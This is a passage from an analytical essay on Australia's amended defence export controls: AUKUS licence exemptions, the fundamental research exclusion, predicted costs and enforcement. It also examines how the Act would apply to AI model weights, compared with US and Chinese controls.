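Nationality is a rough guide to risk. A Singaporean doctoral student may need a permit to see listed technology that an Indian colleague can see without one. A Chinese citizen with permanent residence in Australia doesn't need one either, because they count as an Australian person. Thom had wanted decisions to depend on the individual, the technology and its use. The country list is much easier to administer, because a university can check a student's passport but can't investigate their intentions. However, it may miss a hostile recipient from a friendly country.

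### Trade without licences, and what it leaves out

The AUKUS exemption also removes the permit requirement for most exports from Australia to Britain and the United States by suppliers enrolled with Defence. To use the matching American exemption for military items, businesses also need certification from the American government. The exemptions took effect on 1 September 2024. Defence Export Controls said they would replace about 900 Australian permits a year, covering A$5 billion of trade, and remove the permit requirement for 70% of American exports to Australia that are subject to the main US military export rules.

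Two groups of items remain outside the arrangement. One is the goods and technology on a ministerial exclusion list, which largely follows the American and British exclusions and partly reflects international obligations. The other is items in the Australian Military Sales Program, meaning technology that Australia regards as sovereign capability. These generally need a permit unless they move under an agreement between governments. Most of the exceptions for nationality and security clearance do not apply to either group.

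### Fundamental research

Universities gained most from the new research exclusion, which covers basic or applied research whose results "are intended for public disclosure, or would ordinarily be published or shared broadly". The results must also be free of restrictions on disclosure, "however imposed", for the security or defence of Australia or another country.

Researchers had found the older exemption's test of practical aim hard to apply. Sean O'Byrne, a researcher, told Tesch and Samuel in a submission that any dual-use technology on the List could count as basic or applied, depending on whether the assessor stressed its physical principles or its possible uses. Under the new test, a physicist trying to build a better sensor can email her unpublished designs to a colleague abroad if she intends to publish the results and no security restriction applies. She no longer has to show that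 she is preparing a paper. The exclusion covers both military and dual-use technology and applies to all the Act's offences.

The research exclusion covers technology but not software, so a cryptographer may be able to share the description of a new algorithm without a permit but need one to share the program. Unlike the old exemption, it does not protect basic research that nobody intends to publish. Defence Export Controls regards proprietary research as outside the exclusion. Research subject to American military export rules does not qualify either, because foreign security restrictions also disqualify research.

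Some projects will qualify only in part. In one official example, an international team in Australia is designing a commercial hypersonic vehicle and plans to publish its external shape but not its internal design. Members from countries not on the list may need permits for the unpublished part. Under the guidance, even a temporary restriction on publishing disqualifies research until the restriction ends. That seems stricter than the Act, which refers only to restrictions for security or defence purposes. If a company delays a paper by six months to file a patent, the delay is not obviously a restriction of that kind.

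Official advice has changed on physical exports too. In August 2024, Defence Export Controls said that the exclusion did not apply to exports under the customs regulations, but by December it had reversed this position in its slides. The later reading avoids the odd result of exempting an emailed file while controlling a laptop that carries the same file.

The government therefore answered the universities with exceptions rather than a narrower offence. It also postponed the penalties and set up a working group with the research sector to help write the guidance. The Australian Department of Defence said the Act balanced national security against prosperity and research collaboration. That description is largely fair for published research, but the Act does less for commercial research, where a university must check each foreign team member against the exceptions.

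The amendments also do little about the broader security risks of high rates of international collaboration at Australian universities. Brendan Walker-Munro, Ruby Ioannou and David Mount examined these risks in a 2023 conference paper cited in the department's impact analysis. They urged the government to reconsider both its export controls and its rules on disclosing foreign arrangements. The new offences apply only to listed technology, and none of them requires a university to disclose who funds or employs a foreign partner. Parliament did not adopt Tesch and Samuel's general provision for unlisted technology, so a sensitive project can still fall outside the Act if its technology has not yet been added to the List.

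### Predicted costs and savings

The department estimated that keeping the old system would cost Australia A$706 million over ten years in present value, mainly through delays and paperwork. The amended system would cost A$93 million, a saving of about A$614 million. Without the extra exceptions, the saving would still be A$605 million, so almost all of it comes from faster imports from the United States and from Australian exporters no longer needing permits for AUKUS partners.

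The cost of section 10A is much less certain. The department expected about 150 applications a year for supplies inside Australia. It divided the roughly 2,200 applications that the United States receives each year for similar transfers by 15, the ratio between the sizes of the two economies. This estimate does not account for how many foreign students and researchers each country has. The department acknowledged the uncertainty and tested higher application rates.

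The totals also do not show whether the new offences are worthwhile in themselves. The department thought it impractical to measure the harm from the gaps and did not quantify the security gained. It left out the value of collaborations that researchers might abandon to avoid applying for permits. The estimate is a reasonable case for licence-free trade and for accepting new controls in exchange. It would not justify the same controls in a country that was not offered such trade.

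### Monitoring and enforcement

Border officers can inspect physical goods but have no comparable opportunity to inspect emails. Thom found that Defence could demand specific documents but had no general power to monitor compliance or investigate suspected breaches. It could enter premises only to check members of the 2007 treaty arrangement with the United States. Defence asked to extend these powers to the rest of the Act's controls, but Universities Australia and the Australian Academy of Science called them "warrantless search and seizure powers". As a compromise, Thom proposed giving officials the standard monitoring and investigation powers in Australian federal law, but allowing them to enter premises only with consent or a warrant.

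Five years later, Tesch and Samuel reported that the government had not acted on this recommendation and said it should be a priority. They also noted an "apparent lack of serious, deliberate breaches". This is somewhat reassuring, but a regulator with few means of detecting intangible transfers would probably miss deliberate breaches. The Australian Federal Police also had to conduct any criminal investigation.

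The 2024 amendments let the minister attach conditions to permits to promote compliance, and some of these conditions can continue after the minister revokes the permit. People who supply listed technology under the new sections must keep records for five years, even when an exception exempts them from needing a permit. This duty does not apply to technology that qualifies as fundamental research. By December 2024, Defence Export Controls was describing a graduated approach, with advice for accidental breaches, penalties or loss of permits for opportunistic ones, and the "full force of law" for deliberate ones. It said it would check compliance through audits, data analysis and intelligence reports, and refer suspected breaches to enforcement agencies.

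In 2022, before the changes, the department assessed 3,158 applications, including requests for advice on whether an item needed a permit. Industry made 2,947 of them and universities 67. The AUKUS exemption should make most of the 924 applications for exports to Britain or the United States unnecessary. If the forecast of 150 new applications is right, applicants' total workload will fall considerably, although universities may still have more to do. The department undertook to evaluate the changes from September 2027, three years after they took effect.

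## Applying the Act's rules to AI know-how and model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that, with the code to run them, make up a trained AI model. Australia does not appear to control them as such, although they seem an obvious subject for a law on intangible transfers because developers can email, upload or copy the files that contain them. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Explanatory Statement, Defence and Strategic Goods List 2024* (2024) describes the 47 changes of substance, out of 278 amendments, that the government made when it last replaced the List. None of the 47 concerned AI models, their weights or methods of training them. The closest amendment was an editorial one that added "algorithms" to the examples of technical data. Defence Export Controls thought this had no practical effect, because its assessors already treated the examples as incomplete.

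Some AI systems may be on the List for other reasons. Part 1 covers software and technology associated with listed military items, so a model built to guide a listed missile would probably need a permit. The separate laws on unlisted items could also block the transfer of a general-purpose model to a foreign army. Otherwise, sending an ordinary chatbot's weights out of Australia does not require a permit.

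The closest thing to an AI entry is a proposal about chips. In April 2026 two officials presented planned changes that included entries 3A902 and 4A902, "Integrated circuits and GPUs with AI applications" (de Ceuninck van Capelle and Khan, *The DSGL*, 2026). GPUs are the processors on which developers train and run most AI models. The 9 in each code marks a control that Australia would adopt on its own, not through one of the four international regimes. The officials said the changes were still under review, and they proposed nothing for model weights. In written answers to questions from the session, Defence Export Controls estimated that the changes would take effect within 12 to 18 months, or by October 2027 (*Defence and Strategic Goods List*, 2026). Later in 2026 the Federal Register of Legislation still showed the *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2024* (2024) as the latest version,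 so the chip entries were not yet law.

### Software or technology?

A minister who wanted to list weights would have to decide whether they were "software" or "technology", because the Act treats the two differently. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* (2021) defined software as a collection of programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or convert into executable form. According to the explanatory statement, neither definition changed in substance in 2024. Weights fit these definitions poorly, because they are numbers that a separate program combines with the user's input. But a lawyer could argue that the program does nothing useful without the weights, so the two together are a single piece of software.

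The List counts technical data as technology, and its examples of technical data include formulae and tables. Weights resemble a very large table, and nobody can use the AI system without them. But unlike a blueprint, they are the main part of a product rather than a description of it. Technology still seems the better fit, and the United States chose it, classifying weights under 4E091. The E stands for technology in both countries' lists.

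Classifying weights as software rather than technology would help some developers and hurt others. Parliament limited the fundamental research exclusion to technology. A university team that planned to release a listed model could therefore send the weights to a colleague abroad beforehand without a permit if they were technology, but would need one if they were software. A company that sold its model as a download might prefer the weights to be software, because the 2021 List exempted most software that anyone could buy without restriction and install without much help from the supplier, and it had no matching exemption for technology.

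### Five transfers

If the minister added the weights of advanced models to Part 2 of the List, the Act's text would settle some cases, but deciding others would require inference from wording that Parliament wrote without AI models in mind.

The simplest case is emailing the weights to a collaborator abroad, which is a supply under section 10 and requires a permit unless an exemption applies. Transfers to Britain or the United States will often be exempt, although the University of Queensland's *Important changes to export controls* says researchers must notify Defence before each one. The sender would need a permit to email the weights to a collaborator in Tokyo, but could give her the same file without one if she visited Sydney, because Japan is on the Foreign Country List.

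Section 10A covers access by a foreign employee in Sydney. Under the Australian Department of Defence's *Rules for supplying DSGL technology within Australia* (2024), an AI company would need a permit before giving a Singaporean engineer on a temporary visa the password to the weights, unless she held a recognised security clearance. It is less clear whether the company would need a permit if she could only query the model through an internal tool.

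Copying the weights to an overseas subsidiary is also a supply under section 10, because a subsidiary is a separate legal person. If the company stores the file on its own server abroad and nobody else can open it, there is arguably no supply, because there is no recipient. In practice, the server often belongs to a cloud provider, which may count as a recipient. The law firm Astris Law's briefing *Export Controls for Australian Tech Companies After the Reforms* (2026) warned businesses that develop AI to check their cloud arrangements as well as their offshore staff. A provider that holds only an encrypted copy probably cannot access the weights in any useful sense, but this is an inference.

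The Act might not cover what the subsidiary did next. Section 10B applies to dual-use items only if they are on one of the two sensitive sublists, and the minister would have to add model weights to one separately. (In 2024 the government removed entries for computer software and technology from the "Sensitive" sublist.) Even if the minister added them, the control would end after six or twelve months. This limit matters less for an AI model, which newer ones soon overtake, than for a missile design. If the subsidiary first fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data), lawyers could also dispute whether the result was still the item that came from Australia.

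The hardest case is a company that sells use of its model over the internet and keeps the weights on its own machines. Under the broad reading of access in the explanatory memorandum, every foreign customer who types a question would have access to the weights, so the company would need permission to serve them. Under the narrower reading, customers receive answers, not the information in the weights, so nobody has supplied listed technology to them. This reading seems better, because technology in the List's sense is information, and customers learn almost none of the information in the weights. However, the Act does not expressly exclude such services, and a cautious company would want official advice before relying on the narrower reading. The company might also commit an offence if an answer contained listed technology that was not already public.

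Publishing the weights openly would usually need no approval, since the publication offence for Part 2 applies only after the minister or the Secretary has intervened. The government would have to learn of the release in time to stop it, because it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. After publication, the public domain exemption generally lets everyone else pass the weights on. The Australian Department of Defence's *2024 Update to Defence and Strategic Goods List* confirms that this exemption covers software and technology. But the 2021 List defined public domain material as available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", not counting copyright restrictions. If a developer offers a free download but forbids users to redistribute it, the weights may not meet that definition.

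### The American and Chinese controls

The United States tried to control model weights directly in January 2025. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created entry 4E091 for advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, but it could rise. *The Parting Blow*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the entry did not cover a model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. Publishing a model trained above the threshold would therefore have exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations.

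The rule's text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, settled several points that the Australian Act leaves open. Its conditions for approved data centres abroad let them offer use of models through an interface and did not restrict "intentional publication" of weights. The rule also applied to weights made abroad with controlled American chips, including fine-tuned or compressed versions.

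The American rule also required approved operators to guard against theft by storing controlled weights on dedicated devices and monitoring how fast data left through each interface. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to narrow, secured functions. The Australian permit system imposes no equivalent general duty to protect listed technology.

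The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. It objected to the burden on companies and the harm to relations with countries that faced tighter limits. By October the Commerce Department was consulting, through a notice in the Federal Register (2025), on a programme to promote American AI exports. The episode shows that a control on weights can be politically fragile, but it does not show how well one would work, because developers had not yet had to comply.

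On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of export controls. According to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of core technology for AI agents that serve national defence, key information infrastructure or core government work. It would restrict other listed technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through interfaces. It also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers.

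China's catalogue would simplify licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a Chinese developer might still need a licence for the first release of a restricted model. The catalogue was only a draft, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reported that exporters already had to register some transfers in advance.

Both governments distinguished between handing over a model and letting someone use it. An Australian entry for weights would need a similar express exclusion for use, or developers could not be sure whether they needed permits to serve foreign customers. Australia would be stricter on publication than the American rule, since the minister could forbid a release, but developers would not ordinarily have to apply for approval.

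### The Act as a precedent

Sanders (2024), in *Australia's defense export control regime and critical technologies*, asks how Australia should adapt its export controls to AI. The Act might also serve as a precedent for other countries that want to control model weights, an argument that Sanders does not make and that is reconstructed here. The argument has five premises: a law can cover transfers of data, people can tell what the control lists cover, the lists keep pace with technology, authorities can detect breaches, and research exemptions do not defeat the control.

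The Act gives the most support to the premise about data. Since 2016 it has been a crime in Australia to email listed technology abroad without a permit, and the definition of supply would work as well for weights as for missile designs. The main difficulty is that permits restrain only people who choose to supply something. They do not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing weights, and a developer whose weights are stolen has not supplied them. A government can respond with security duties like the American ones, and Australia's minister could perhaps impose some of them as permit conditions. But those conditions would not bind a developer that never sent its weights abroad or shared them with a foreigner, because it would not need a permit.

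It is harder to show that people can tell what is listed. The List has more than 2,500 item codes and runs to about 350 pages, according to the law firm Moulis Legal's briefing *When privacy meets security*. The American threshold was a single number, but ArentFox Schiff suggested that classifying a model could still be very difficult, because a developer had to compare its model with the most advanced published one. A fixed threshold would be much easier to apply. Few organisations can afford the largest training runs, and those that can know roughly how much computing they used. They would have less trouble than the physicists who had to decide whether their research had a practical aim. A small company that adapted someone else's model would have more difficulty, because it might not know how the original developer had trained it.

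Australia has been slow to update the List. The government says it does so every 12 to 24 months, but the 2024 version came three years after the previous one, and the next may take as long. Sanders argues that control lists go out of date quickly, especially for AI, which developers can adapt to new purposes. Her example is a system designed to recognise pastries, which others adapted within a year to detect cancer cells. A fixed computing threshold for weights would also gradually miss models that the government had meant to control, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing.

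A defender of the Act could reply that the minister can amend the List without new legislation, and can act before a technology matures. In 2024 the government listed quantum computers above a certain performance, although Defence Export Controls believed that none yet existed. The news site InnovationAus reported in *New export control regime captures quantum computing* that the listing provoked an outcry from the Australian industry, which feared for its research. This shows that a government can list a technology early if it accepts opposition from industry, but not that it can revise a threshold as often as AI would require. Sanders herself thinks that relatively minor changes would let the Australian system cope with new technologies. She also notes that specialised hardware, such as semiconductors, can be easier to control than software, which supports the decision to propose entries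 for chips first.

The weakest premise is that unauthorised transfers can be detected. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and Defence Export Controls relies heavily on organisations to check themselves. In its slides, Defence Export Controls (2025) says that most organisations are prepared to comply voluntarily and encourages them to audit their own conduct. Later that year, its *DEC Hear from the Regulator presentation* (2025) described a self-assessment tool, due for a pilot in November, and a programme for organisations to report their own suspected breaches. These measures can catch mistakes by honest companies but are unlikely to expose someone who wants to hide a transfer.

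Transfers of model weights may be somewhat easier to monitor than the emails and drawings that the Act mostly covers. Only a few companies hold the most advanced weights, and the files are often hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a developer that monitors outgoing data may notice a transfer. Detection depends on the developer's own security, which the Act does not regulate, and monitoring outgoing data would not catch an employee who carries the file out on a drive.

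The research exclusion leaves closed commercial models largely controlled, because their developers do not intend to publish them. The explanatory statement relies on an international manual on research statistics to define basic and applied research. The manual has a third category, experimental development, for work on new or improved products. A large training run for a commercial model may belong in that category, and the exclusion would then not cover it even if the company planned to release the weights. It is uncertain whether the exclusion covers the weights when a laboratory publishes a paper about a model but does not release them. The laboratory could argue that the weights came from fundamental research because it had published the results. Officials would probably answer that the weights are themselves an unpublished result, as they did in their guidance for the internal design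 of the hypersonic vehicle.

A more serious objection is that the exemptions cover the transfers that spread a model furthest. A developer might need a permit to send weights to one engineer in Singapore, but could normally publish them to the whole world without one. The reply is that the control is meant to preserve a lead by keeping the best private models from rivals, not to suppress abilities that anyone can download. That aim is coherent, and the American rule's rising threshold had the same logic, but the control's value depends on how far closed models stay ahead of open ones. If the worry is that a model could help someone make a weapon, a control that permits open release does little unless the minister is willing to forbid publication, which is the power Australian researchers objected to most strongly.
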